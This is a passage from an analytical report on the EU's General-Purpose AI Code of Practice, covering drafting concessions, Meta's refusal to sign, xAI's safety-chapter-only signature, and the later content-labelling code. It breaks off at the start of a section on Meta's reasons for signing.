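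Elsewhere the copyright chapter became stricter. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) explained that the third draft required signatories to make "reasonable efforts" not to crawl piracy websites. The final Code requires them to exclude such sites, according to Andrews. Freshfields, another law firm, found that throughout the chapter the drafters had replaced promises of "best efforts" with unqualified commitments, making compliance significantly harder. The drafters also required each signatory to set out its copyright policy in a single document and make particular people responsible for it.

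Outside testing was the main point of dispute in the safety chapter. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) required signatories to obtain an independent external assessment before releasing a model with systemic risk, unless the model was sufficiently safe. Project DISCO, a technology-industry blog, objected that legislators had explicitly rejected mandatory external assessments when they negotiated the Act. The final Code still calls for independent evaluators, but it excuses a company if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the company searches early and cannot find a qualified evaluator.

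### The dispute over concessions

Members of the European Parliament complained that the Commission had conceded too much. Brando Benifei, who had helped lead the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, said that model providers had "obtained important concessions" and so had no excuse not to uphold the Code. He and four other members alleged that the Commission had allowed provisions on public transparency to be removed at the last minute, and that the final text was weaker on assessing and mitigating risk. They also objected that most providers had reportedly received the full text of the final draft, while the Parliament had not been consulted on significant changes.

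The industry's account partly agrees with theirs. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which criticized the Code, acknowledged that the drafters had streamlined the safety measures. Google, a leading signatory, wrote that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals "than where it began". These statements show that both thought the text had moved at least partly in the industry's direction, but they don't prove that the drafters made changes to win signatures.

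The drafters had defended their method in March, in their opening statement to the third draft, before the final text and the complaints about it. They said that the AI Office had chosen them for their expertise and independence, including their lack of financial interests, and that they had used feedback from industry, academia and civil society, with 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second. They also said they had lightened some measures because the burden of a measure had to be proportionate to its purpose, a reason unrelated to signatures. They wanted the Code to recognise less burdensome ways for a company to achieve equal or better safety.

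This is a reasonable defence against the charge that companies dictated the text, but it doesn't address the complaint about last-minute changes, which came later. The drafters also held separate workshops for providers. The Commission was less concerned about keeping its distance from the companies. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, presented the Code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", and invited all providers to sign on that basis.

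### Why a softer text is a rival explanation

If companies signed because the Code had become easier to follow, their signatures are weaker evidence of the value of lighter supervision. In the participation condition, (A − S) + F + R > X, regulatory relief increases the left side and softer measures reduce the right. A signature shows only that the left side was larger, not which of these changes led the company to sign.

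In the earlier worked example, regulatory relief was worth €16.25 million a year to the large company, but signing added €30 million in costs (X), so the company needed a gain in reputation to make signing worthwhile. Now suppose the drafters drop the most expensive requirements it objects to, and X falls to €15 million. The company signs even if its reputation gains nothing, although the Commission has not improved its offer. If the Commission then withdrew the relief, the company would refuse again unless its reputation gained more than €15 million. Without a gain in reputation, the company needs both the concessions and the relief to sign, so it would be wrong to give either one all the credit.

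Nobody asked companies to sign the third draft, so there is no direct evidence of who would have accepted it. Comparing the chapters helps a little. By most accounts the safety chapter became lighter, while the copyright chapter lost its measure on other companies' datasets but became stricter in several other respects. If the content alone had decided the matter, more companies should have signed the safety chapter and refused the copyright one, but only xAI did. The developers of the other leading models on the list accepted both, including Google, which had objected to the treatment of copyright. Something besides a softer text must have helped to persuade them, perhaps easier compliance or the embarrassment of signing only part of the Code.

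Easier compliance was a limited benefit for copyright because, as Slaughter and May pointed out, following the Code is separate from obeying EU copyright law. The copyright chapter helps a company show that it has the copyright policy the AI Act requires, but a rightsholder can still sue a signatory for infringement.

Concessions can also reduce the value of the relief. The five members of Parliament argued that the Code narrowed the scope of the Act, which created legal uncertainty. If they are right, a signatory could carry out every measure and still not comply with the Act. A softer text is easier to comply with, but it may give a company less protection if a regulator or court reads the Act more strictly.

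## Meta's refusal to sign

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code. He wrote on LinkedIn that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). He said the Code creates "a number of legal uncertainties" for developers and contains measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He added that this "over-reach" would throttle the most advanced models in Europe and stunt European companies hoping to build on them, according to Kroet, in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*.

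Kaplan had already attacked the Code in February 2025, when he called it "unworkable and infeasible" at a Brussels event and said Meta would not sign it in its present form (Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli, *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*). The drafters later softened some measures, but Meta still refused. Meta announced its decision the same day the Commission published its guidelines on how it would treat signatories, so Meta, like OpenAI and Mistral, had probably decided before it could study them.

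A Commission spokesperson replied that the Code was a "voluntary tool, but a solid benchmark", and warned that companies complying by other means risked closer scrutiny, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta will not sign EU AI code of conduct*. The Commission answers Kaplan's legal argument with its general position that the Code adds no burdens beyond those in the Act.

### Whether the Code goes beyond the Act

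Reporters did not quote Kaplan naming any particular measure. The best guide to what he meant is the criticism of the final Code by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that includes Meta. The group said that several copyright measures fell outside the Act's scope, including those on complaints, search engines and new ways for rightsholders to opt out, according to Piracy Monitor's *EU's AI Code of Practice includes transparency, copyright and security requirements*.

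Some measures only add detail to a duty in the Act, while others are harder to find there:

| Subject | The Act's requirement | The signatory's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-outs | A policy for identifying and respecting them | Obey robots.txt and other suitable machine-readable signals |
| Infringing output | Nothing specific | Use technical safeguards to stop models from reproducing training content unlawfully |
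| Complaints | Nothing specific | Name a contact and act on rightsholders' complaints within a reasonable time |
| Evaluation | State-of-the-art evaluations, including adversarial testing | Use independent external evaluators, with exceptions |
| Serious incidents | Report without undue delay | Send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The deadlines for reporting incidents are a fair reading of "undue delay". The measures on output, complaints and external evaluators are more debatable. The legal scholar Martin Ebers criticised the third draft in *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025). He argued that the Act requires adversarial testing but no independent external assessment, and that neither the Act nor EU copyright law requires a developer to prevent infringement by products built on its model. In his view, the Code could clarify existing duties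 but not add new ones, however reasonable.

Of the three main measures that Ebers attacked, the drafters deleted the one on other companies' datasets and softened the one on external evaluators, but strengthened the one on infringing output. Signatories promised only "reasonable efforts" in the third draft but now commit to putting safeguards in place, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26*.

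The copyright objection has a good answer. IAPP's *The EU AI Act and copyrights compliance* points out that the Act requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law but does not specify what the policy should contain. Something has to specify the contents, and a policy with no safeguards against unlawful copying, or no way to complain about it, would have little substance. The trade group's complaint about search engines is also weak, because the Code, in the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, only encourages companies with a search engine to make sure that websites opting out of AI training do not suffer in their search results.

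Ebers's constitutional objection is also much weaker now. He expected the Commission to approve the Code through an implementing act, which cannot lawfully add to the legislation, but the Commission relied on a finding of adequacy instead. His practical worry still applies, because the AI Office will probably judge companies that have not signed partly by comparing them with the Code.

Kaplan was therefore right that parts of the Code go further than the Act's wording. But "far beyond" is an exaggeration for most of the Code, and lawyers can reasonably disagree about the rest.

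### Whether the Code creates legal uncertainty

The Code does leave signatories with legal risk. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) warns that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. The copyright chapter also requires signatories to check that their copyright policies satisfy each member state's version of EU copyright law.

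Some commitments are also vague. Besides robots.txt, signatories must respect other "appropriate" opt-out signals, including widely adopted ones that developers and rightsholders generally agree on in EU-level talks. A company signing in 2025 could not know which signals would qualify. In the safety chapter, the drafters removed detail on what a Safety and Security Framework should contain and relied more on general principles, which left "a lack of clarity", according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Companies had complained that earlier drafts were too prescriptive, so the drafters could hardly have given them both less prescription and more clarity.

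But Meta still faces most of this uncertainty after refusing to sign. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two unsettled questions about the Act's copyright duty, namely which opt-out signals count besides robots.txt and whether the duty covers training outside the EU. According to the Act's preamble, it does cover such training. Both questions arise from the law, so they affect Meta as much as Google. In November 2025 a Munich court held that song lyrics memorised and reproduced by OpenAI's model were infringing copies, and Meta could face a similar claim whether or not it signed.

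Lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry thought companies faced more uncertainty if they didn't sign the Code. They warned of a two-tier system that shields signatories and exposes other companies to immediate legal risk, according to Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*. They overstated the immediate danger, since the Commission could not fine anyone for another year, but a company that doesn't sign must work out its own way to prove compliance without knowing whether the AI Office will accept it. Gustavo Gil Gasiola similarly argued in Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that the Code could clarify duties that the Act leaves vague.

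Kaplan's complaint about uncertainty is therefore weaker than his complaint about scope. The Code adds some vague promises, but a company that doesn't sign has to rely on the wording of the Act, which is vaguer.

### Other explanations for the refusal

Kaplan may have meant what he wrote, in which case the cost of the extra measures is the most direct explanation for Meta's refusal. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, considers the transparency and safety chapters easy for leading developers to follow but calls copyright the "thornier issue". That fits the trade group's focus on copyright, but it doesn't explain why Meta also refused the safety chapter, which it could have signed alone, as xAI did.

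Bruegel probably underestimates the burden of the safety chapter. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), external evaluators need adequate access, which can include a model's internal activations, its chains of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and versions with the fewest safety restrictions. A signatory must also give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its Framework within five business days of confirming it, and review the Framework at least once a year.

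Meta already had its own safety policy, the Frontier AI Framework, when it refused to sign. Version 1.1 is dated 14 July 2025, four days before the refusal. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Treatment* (2025) compares the framework with the Code's measures. As with OpenAI and Anthropic, an existing framework should have reduced the cost of adopting the safety chapter. Kaplan gave no estimate of that cost, so how much it mattered is an inference.

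#### Open weights and the 2027 deadline

Meta also released its Llama models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. This makes the Code's safety measures harder to carry out. They include monitoring a model after release and protecting its safeguards, which can be removed by fine-tuning (training the model further). A company can't monitor every copy on other people's computers or recall a dangerous one.

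The drafters made allowances for open models. Freshfields notes that a signatory no longer has to protect a model's weights from theft once it has published them. On copyright, COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that an open-source developer only has to warn users in the documentation that infringing uses are prohibited, because a ban of its own would conflict with its licence. Mistral, which also publishes the weights of large models, signed the code. Open release may have contributed to Meta's decision, but Kaplan's quoted remarks do not mention it, and the explanation has become less convincing since Meta started keeping its best models closed.

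The transition period could also have made signing less urgent, though this is an inference from the timetable. Meta has until August 2027 to bring Llama models that were on the EU market before August 2025 into line with the Act. But every established developer had the same extension for its older models, and it does not cover the Muse models Meta has released since April 2026.

#### Fines and disputes with Brussels

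Meta may have doubted that the Commission would ever impose a large fine under the AI Act, though there is no direct evidence of this. Its recent experience suggested otherwise, since the Commission fined Apple and Meta a combined €700 million under its digital competition rules in April 2025, according to Volpicelli and colleagues. But a company could also conclude from those fines that the Commission would find reasons to fine it even if it signed the code.

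Meta's wider disputes with Brussels are better documented, but there is less evidence that they influenced this decision. Meta had already declined to join the AI Pact, an earlier voluntary scheme in which companies promised to start applying the Act before they had to. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI joined it, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. All four later signed the Code. This suggests that Meta objected to the EU's approach in general, or at least saw little value in pleasing the Commission.

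But Meta has also stayed out of a voluntary scheme in the United States, which its dispute with the EU can't explain. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House was urging Meta to submit its models for a government review that OpenAI, Google and others had already joined. Meta doesn't refuse every pledge, however. It later accepted a European code on labelling AI-generated content and joined an accord that AI executives signed at the White House.

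Meta agreed to the Commission's terms in another case, when it faced a possible fine in an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In November 2026 it settled by promising to let EU users report illegal content on Facebook and Instagram in two clicks, according to Stanciuc's *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (2026). Meta made a specific change to end that investigation, whereas the Code would have committed it to many changes in return for a lower risk of fines that the Commission could not yet impose.

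#### Support from the US government

At the February event, Kaplan said that the new US administration was prepared to defend American technology companies, and that Meta would make sure it understood "what we experience". In the weeks before late April, the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code in its current form. The Commission confirmed receiving the letter, which called the Code excessively burdensome, according to a person familiar with it.

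The administration kept up its criticism after other companies signed. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, said on 30 July that American companies were being forced to sign to get access to the EU market (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Forcing AI companies to sign EU AI code is 'unfortunate'*). A former EU policymaker strongly rejected his account. The Commission had put pressure on companies by promising closer scrutiny of those that didn't sign, but access to the market does not legally depend on signing, and Meta has kept its access without doing so.

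US government support probably made refusing less risky for Meta, since a heavy fine could start a trade dispute. But it can't explain why Meta decided differently from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which had the same support. According to Euronews (2025), an EU official said in May 2025 that the change of administration had not caused American companies to pull back from the Code. Meta may have relied on Washington more than the others did, but there is no public evidence that the administration asked it to refuse.

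### Meta's models since the refusal

Meta replaced its flagship Llama series with a new one called Muse. It has released some Muse models openly, but not the most capable ones.

| Release in 2026 | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark | Closed |
| August | Glimmer, a smaller model derived from Muse Spark | Open |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Undecided at release |
| October | Muse Wonder | Closed |
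| October | Muse Spark Open | Open |

Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said that Muse Wonder matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding, financial and legal work (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). He also said that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

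These choices affect Meta's obligations under the Act. Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and a standard open-source licence, so it probably qualifies for the exemption from the two sets of documentation. Muse Spark Open might qualify too, if its licence is free enough and it does not carry systemic risk. Muse Wonder can't qualify, because its weights are closed. A model that matches ChatGPT and Claude also very probably took more than 10^25 operations to train, in which case the Act presumes that it carries systemic risk. Meta would then have to provide the AI Office with evaluations, risk assessments and incident reports if it offered the model in the EU, and it could not rely on the Code to do so.

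Meta must publish a training summary for every Muse model on the EU market, including open models. Outsiders can check this more easily than the rest of Meta's compliance, because the summary is public while documentation and any gap analysis go to the AI Office. Kitson discusses the open-source exemption but does not report whether Meta has published a summary or explained how it complies by other means. Meta's compliance with the Act is therefore unclear, and its refusal to sign is not evidence of a breach.

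*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, found that signatories were no more open about training data or computing costs than other developers. It compared the transparency of 39 models, 18 of them from signatories. The signatories scored slightly higher overall, almost entirely because they documented intended and acceptable uses better. The comparison covers only 13 developers, and many of the non-signatories are research labs, so it provides little evidence about Meta in particular.

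Kitson reported that Meta had still not signed the Code as of late October 2026, but the company planned to expand in Europe. According to *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν* (Κωστάκη, 2026), the Commission confirmed on 30 November that Meta had told it about the coming EU release of its Muse agent, an AI assistant that carries out tasks for users.

### The cost of refusing

No fine, order or lost sale has been publicly linked to Meta's refusal. The most likely consequence is extra work answering requests for information, but the Commission need not publish those requests, and it has had the power to enforce them only since August 2026. Meta launched the Muse agent in September but had not yet released it in the EU at the end of November. That delay could have many causes, including data protection and the rules for online platforms, so it can't be attributed to Meta's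 refusal.

Meta's refusal has also not stopped companies that signed the code from distributing its models. Google and Amazon both offer Muse Spark Open through their cloud services, so any harm to Meta's reputation was not enough to deter two of its main competitors.

Meta declined to sign, although it is among the companies with the largest possible fines under the Act and so, on paper, among those with the most to gain from lighter treatment. A large maximum fine can be a weak incentive if the company thinks a fine is unlikely. In the earlier example, which used assumed probabilities, lower expected fines and less paperwork were worth about €16 million a year to a company of Meta's size, or roughly 0.01% of turnover. Mark Zuckerberg has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to AI infrastructure, so even a small restriction on how Meta builds or releases its models could matter more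 to the company than those savings.

Meta's continued absence in 2026 is more informative than its original refusal, because smaller fines became a real benefit only when the Commission gained the power to fine that August. But by then, signing would have meant publicly reversing Kaplan's position, which may have kept Meta out even if the offer had become attractive. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all signed, and they face larger maximum fines than Meta does because their turnovers are higher. The size of the possible fine does not explain who joined, and the prospect of a smaller one was not enough to persuade Meta.

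## xAI's signature of the safety chapter alone

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shared Meta's dislike of the copyright rules but signed part of the Code anyway. On 31 July 2025, two days before the duties took effect, it announced on X that it "supports AI safety" and would sign the Safety and Security chapter. It added that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were an over-reach, according to Shah, in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. xAI didn't reply when Reuters asked whether it would sign the other two chapters. In September 2026 the European Commission still listed it as a signatory of the safety chapter only.

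### What xAI turned down and what it still owes

According to the European Commission's FAQ, a company can opt out of any chapter of the Code but then loses the easier way to demonstrate compliance with the duties that chapter covers. xAI can therefore rely on the Code for the safety duties but, like Meta, must demonstrate compliance with the documentation and copyright duties another way.

xAI accepted ten of the Code's twelve commitments by signing only the safety chapter. The other two chapters contain one commitment each.

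The transparency chapter is mostly about record-keeping. Its Model Documentation Form covers a model's architecture, training methods, data sources and energy consumption, according to The Decoder. Signatories may use another format if it contains the same information, and they don't have to publish any of it. The *Model Documentation Form* explains that they give some items to companies that build on the model, and give the AI Office its items only on request.

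The copyright chapter asks for more changes in conduct. The table compares both chapters with the duties that xAI has under the Act anyway.

| Subject | Required by the Act | Added by the chapters xAI declined |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office on request | Cover every item on the form and keep old versions for 10 years |
| Companies building on the model | Give them enough information to understand it | Answer further requests within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances |
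| Web crawling | Have a policy for respecting opt-outs | Obey robots.txt, don't bypass paywalls, avoid listed piracy sites and publish details of the crawlers |
| Rightsholders' complaints | Nothing specific | Provide a contact and an online complaints procedure |
| Infringing output | Nothing specific | Build in technical safeguards and prohibit infringing uses |
| Summary of training content | Publish it on the official template | Nothing |

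xAI gained little by declining the transparency chapter, because the Act already requires most of the same documentation. It even accepted some documentation commitments by signing the safety chapter, which covers the additional records that the Act requires for models with systemic risk, according to AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025). Declining the copyright chapter spared it more. Freshfields notes that even the requirement to put one copyright policy for all models in a single document could be difficult for a company with many versions.

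### How much the safety chapter added

When xAI signed, it had only a draft safety policy, published in February 2025. The draft (xAI, 2025) listed tests of dangerous knowledge and skills, such as virology and hacking, but left the pass marks as "X%" with examples beside them. It applied only to models that xAI had not yet begun developing. xAI promised an update within three months but took six. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report.

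The safety chapter therefore required a bigger change from xAI than from OpenAI or Anthropic, which already had working policies. A signatory must have a finished Safety and Security Framework, report to the AI Office on the risks of each model it releases, and divide up responsibility for those risks. xAI's draft proposed "risk owners" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), ownership is only one of four responsibilities that a signatory must assign, along with oversight, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people responsible must have enough staff, money and computing power.

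xAI published a finished framework on 20 August 2025, three weeks after its announcement. In it, xAI (2025) set two numerical conditions for releasing a model:

- it must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry;
- it must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

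*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the framework did very little to reduce risk and that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues harmful goals of its own. The limit is lenient, since a model that lied 49 percent of the time would pass. It matches the example figure in the February draft, so signing the Code doesn't appear to have made xAI stricter on this point.

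The next version, in December 2025, kept both limits. In it, xAI (2025) said it complied with California's new law on frontier AI, which requires large developers to publish such frameworks. The Code had a visible effect only in the version of 30 June 2026. There, xAI (2026) cited the safety chapter and adopted its four main risk areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation, which had not been a separate category before. xAI also committed to a full risk assessment at least once a year and to security that addresses state-sponsored attackers, whereas earlier versions had aimed to stop only non-state thieves. The new version dropped the two numerical limits.

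xAI made these changes eleven months after signing and about a month before the Commission could fine providers. The approaching deadline may have mattered more than the signature, since xAI had to comply with Article 55 either way. The signature better explains why the company organised its new framework around the Code. How well xAI follows the framework is harder to judge, because the most detailed evidence goes to the AI Office.

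#### The Grok image scandal

xAI has faced regulatory trouble in Europe despite signing the safety chapter. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X got Grok to undress real people, including children, in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that they generated and spread at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Commission is investigating under the Digital Services Act, and the Code gives signatories no protection from that law. Such images are not among the four risk areas in xAI's latest framework, although the company says it may assess other risks.

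#### Who the signature binds after the SpaceX takeover

xAI now belongs to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. In April 2026 SpaceX warned investors that the investigations into sexually abusive images could cost xAI access to some markets, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). In a later filing, SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the company named the EU AI Act among the laws that could raise its AI business's costs, delay new systems or force it to change features.

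By August 2026 the provider of Grok had changed its name from xAI LLC to SpacexAI LLC. A name change doesn't create a new company, so xAI's signature should still apply. SpaceX itself has not signed the Code, and xAI's signature wouldn't automatically cover models from SpaceX's other subsidiaries.

### Disclosing training data in Europe and California

xAI published its first summary of training content in July 2026, for Grok 4.5, according to Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*. That was eleven months after the duty took effect. Any Grok model that xAI launched in the EU in the meantime should also have had a summary, unless it counted as a version of an older model, for which the deadline is August 2027.

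In its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), xAI ticked "No" for the template's question about whether it had signed the Code's commitments on copyright opt-outs. It said that it respects opt-out signals, but its only example was X users who had opted out of training. In the field for the most relevant web domains, it listed types of website, such as patent databases and government resources, without naming any.

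The company, renamed SpacexAI, published a fuller version on 12 August, ten days after the Commission gained its power to fine providers. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which also covers Grok 4.6, it again ticked "No" but described two practices close to the commitments it had declined. It uses a US government list of piracy markets when deciding which websites to exclude, and it respects instructions not to train on crawled web content.

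These promises are looser than the Code's. A signatory must exclude websites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent infringers, while SpacexAI treats an American list as one "signal". It also doesn't mention robots.txt. Still, the company became more open without signing the copyright chapter. In December 2025 it had not disclosed its crawler's name or how websites could opt out, according to Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, and the summaries at least name the crawler. The AI Office's first formal requests for information can't have prompted the fuller summary, because they were sent on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Act's publication duty and the start of enforcement are more likely causes.

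xAI has fought a similar duty in the United States. On 29 December 2025 it sued to block a California law, AB 2013, that requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also argued that the law unconstitutionally forces it to speak, as Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains. Sokhansanj considers the law modest on its face. Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply with it, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*.

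In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case, because xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" and had not shown it was likely to win (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). xAI appealed. The appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026).

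### Why xAI signed only the safety chapter

xAI may have picked the chapter that would cost it least. The length of the safety chapter and the state of xAI's own policy in July 2025 suggest otherwise, since the company had a lot of work to do. But a commitment costs little while nobody enforces it, and the Commission had promised not to reproach signatories for incomplete work during the first year. xAI's August 2025 framework, with its lenient limits, is consistent with a company that expected to do the expensive part later or not at all.

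The safety chapter may also have offered xAI the largest saving in the participation condition, because Article 55 is vague about which evaluations are good enough. The saving from the transparency chapter would be small, because the documentation duties are more like a checklist that xAI could meet without much help from the Code.

xAI's own explanation was that it supports AI safety. Its conduct in California gives this some support. The day after suing over the training-data law, it updated its framework to comply with the state's frontier AI law, and it does not appear to have challenged that law in court. It drew the same line there as it had in Europe, accepting safety rules and opposing disclosure of its training data. But complying with a compulsory law is weak evidence of conviction, and a company strongly committed to the chapter's principles would probably not have released Grok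 4 without a safety report about three weeks before announcing that it would sign.

The best-supported explanation is that xAI wanted to protect itself on copyright and training data. xAI singled out the copyright provisions in its statement and later went to court to keep its datasets secret. Rightsholders can sue whether or not xAI signs the copyright chapter, but by not signing, it avoids having to publish details of its crawlers and run a complaints procedure, both of which could help rightsholders find evidence for a claim.

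Concerns about copyright alone can't explain why xAI also declined the transparency chapter, whose records are mostly confidential. A broader reluctance to reveal how it trains its models would explain both refusals, although the Act requires much of the same information anyway. xAI may have declined the transparency chapter partly in protest, since its statement criticised the Act as well as the Code.

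### Separate chapters or a single package

The Code separates the safety chapter from the other two for a practical reason. Most providers have no model with systemic risk, so to sign a single package, small developers would have had to accept ten commitments written for the largest ones. It is less clear whether a company with duties under all three chapters should be able to choose among them.

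Suppose a code has only a safety chapter and a copyright chapter, and two companies differ only in how much the copyright measures would cost them. The figures are invented and are in millions of euros a year. The benefits include less paperwork, lower expected fines and a better reputation.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety chapter: benefit minus extra cost | 10 − 4 = +6 | 10 − 4 = +6 |
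| Copyright chapter: benefit minus extra cost | 5 − 15 = −10 | 5 − 8 = −3 |
| Both chapters together | −4 | +3 |
| Choice if the chapters are separate | Safety only | Safety only |
| Choice if it must sign both or neither | Neither | Both |

If companies can sign chapters separately, a company that objects to the full code can still sign the safety chapter. But a company that would have accepted the copyright chapter to get the benefits of the safety chapter can now leave it out. Which design is better depends on how many companies of each kind there are and how much the regulator values each chapter.

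A partial signature can also have a cost, such as bad publicity or closer scrutiny. Suppose this cost is €4 million. Company A still signs only the safety chapter, because a gain of €2 million is better than nothing. Company B now gains €2 million from signing one chapter and €3 million from signing both, so it signs both. If the cost of a partial signature is the right size, offering the chapters separately gets the best available result from each company.

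The large developers' choices look more like this last case. Even Google signed every chapter despite its complaints about copyright, and only xAI signed one chapter without the others. xAI was probably closer to Company A and would have rejected a single package, given its strong objections to the copyright provisions and its later lawsuit in California. Offering the chapters separately did not persuade Meta, which turned down the safety chapter too.

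The gain from xAI's partial signature was modest, since Article 55 already bound the company. The AI Office got a framework organised around the Code, which is easier to compare with those of other signatories. xAI could present itself as a supporter of the Code's safety rules while avoiding the copyright measures that would have constrained how it collects data. The Commission could make signing only part of the Code less attractive without merging the chapters, for example by routinely requesting a gap analysis, which it now only suggests, for each chapter a company leaves out.

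## Two pledges that Meta signed in 2026

Within fifteen months of refusing the Code, Meta signed two other pledges about AI. In July 2026 it joined the content-labelling code, for which the Commission offered almost the same lighter supervision as it had for the Code. In September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, signed an accord at the White House that didn't include such an offer. A general dislike of pledges can't explain all three choices. xAI faced the same choices and decided differently from Meta on two of them.

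### What the content-labelling code requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to mark their output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Organisations that use these systems professionally, which the Act calls deployers, must disclose deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest. The European Commission published the content-labelling code on 10 June, according to its *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice* (2026). The code has one section for providers and one for deployers.

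PPC Land (2026), a news site about digital marketing, describes the measures in detail. Providers that sign commit to:

- mark images, audio and video twice, with digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark;
- watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words), although watermarks may be less reliable in shorter passages;
- offer a free tool for detecting their systems' output, and delete whatever people submit to it straight after the check;
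- make their detection tools work with those of other companies by 2 February 2027.

Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may sometimes charge a fee for detection. The drafters considered letting companies use a provenance certificate instead of watermarking text, but dropped that option from the final version.

Deployers that sign the transparency code agree to use visible labels, either a free EU icon or an equivalent. Videos need the label at the start and after advertising breaks, and articles need it near the headline or in the colophon. Media companies can rely on an exception for text they review editorially, as IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains.

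### Nearly the same offer as in 2025

The European Commission said that for signatories, "future enforcement will be focused on monitoring adherence to the code", and promised them more predictability and less administrative work. As with the General-Purpose AI Code, companies that don't sign may have to do a gap analysis and answer more requests for information, according to the Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026).

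The new offer was better in one respect, because a signatory can rely on the content-labelling code whichever authority is responsible. The AI Office shares enforcement with national authorities and the EU's data protection supervisor, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). A company outside the code may have to justify its methods to several of these authorities. Meta may gain less from this advantage than most signatories, because the Act lets the AI Office supervise systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

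In 2025 the Commission promised a year of leniency to signatories that had not finished their work, but it made no similar promise in its answers about the content-labelling code. Providers of systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking rules, whether or not they sign.

The signature form also made every signature conditional on the Commission and the AI Board finding the code adequate. OpenAI had set the same condition for its own signature in 2025.

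### Who signed

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, around half of them small, recently founded companies, according to the European Commission (2026). The Commission's list has since grown to 95 signatories for the providers' section and 192 for the deployers' section, with some organisations on both. The deployers include Lufthansa, Bulgari, the National Bank of Romania and the European Court of Auditors.

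The Code had only 26 signatories at the same stage, but very few companies develop general-purpose models, while any business that publishes deepfakes or AI-written news has duties under Article 50. The content-labelling code's higher count therefore doesn't mean that it was more attractive.

Meta signed only the providers' section, as did Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, so its signature is not partial in the way xAI's was in 2025. xAI is not listed in either section, under its old name or its new one, and does not appear to have explained its absence. Grok generates images, so xAI has the same duty as its competitors to mark them.

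Amazon is also missing, although it signed the whole Code in 2025. A company's decision on one EU code therefore did not reliably predict its decision on the next.

### Meta's reasons for signing

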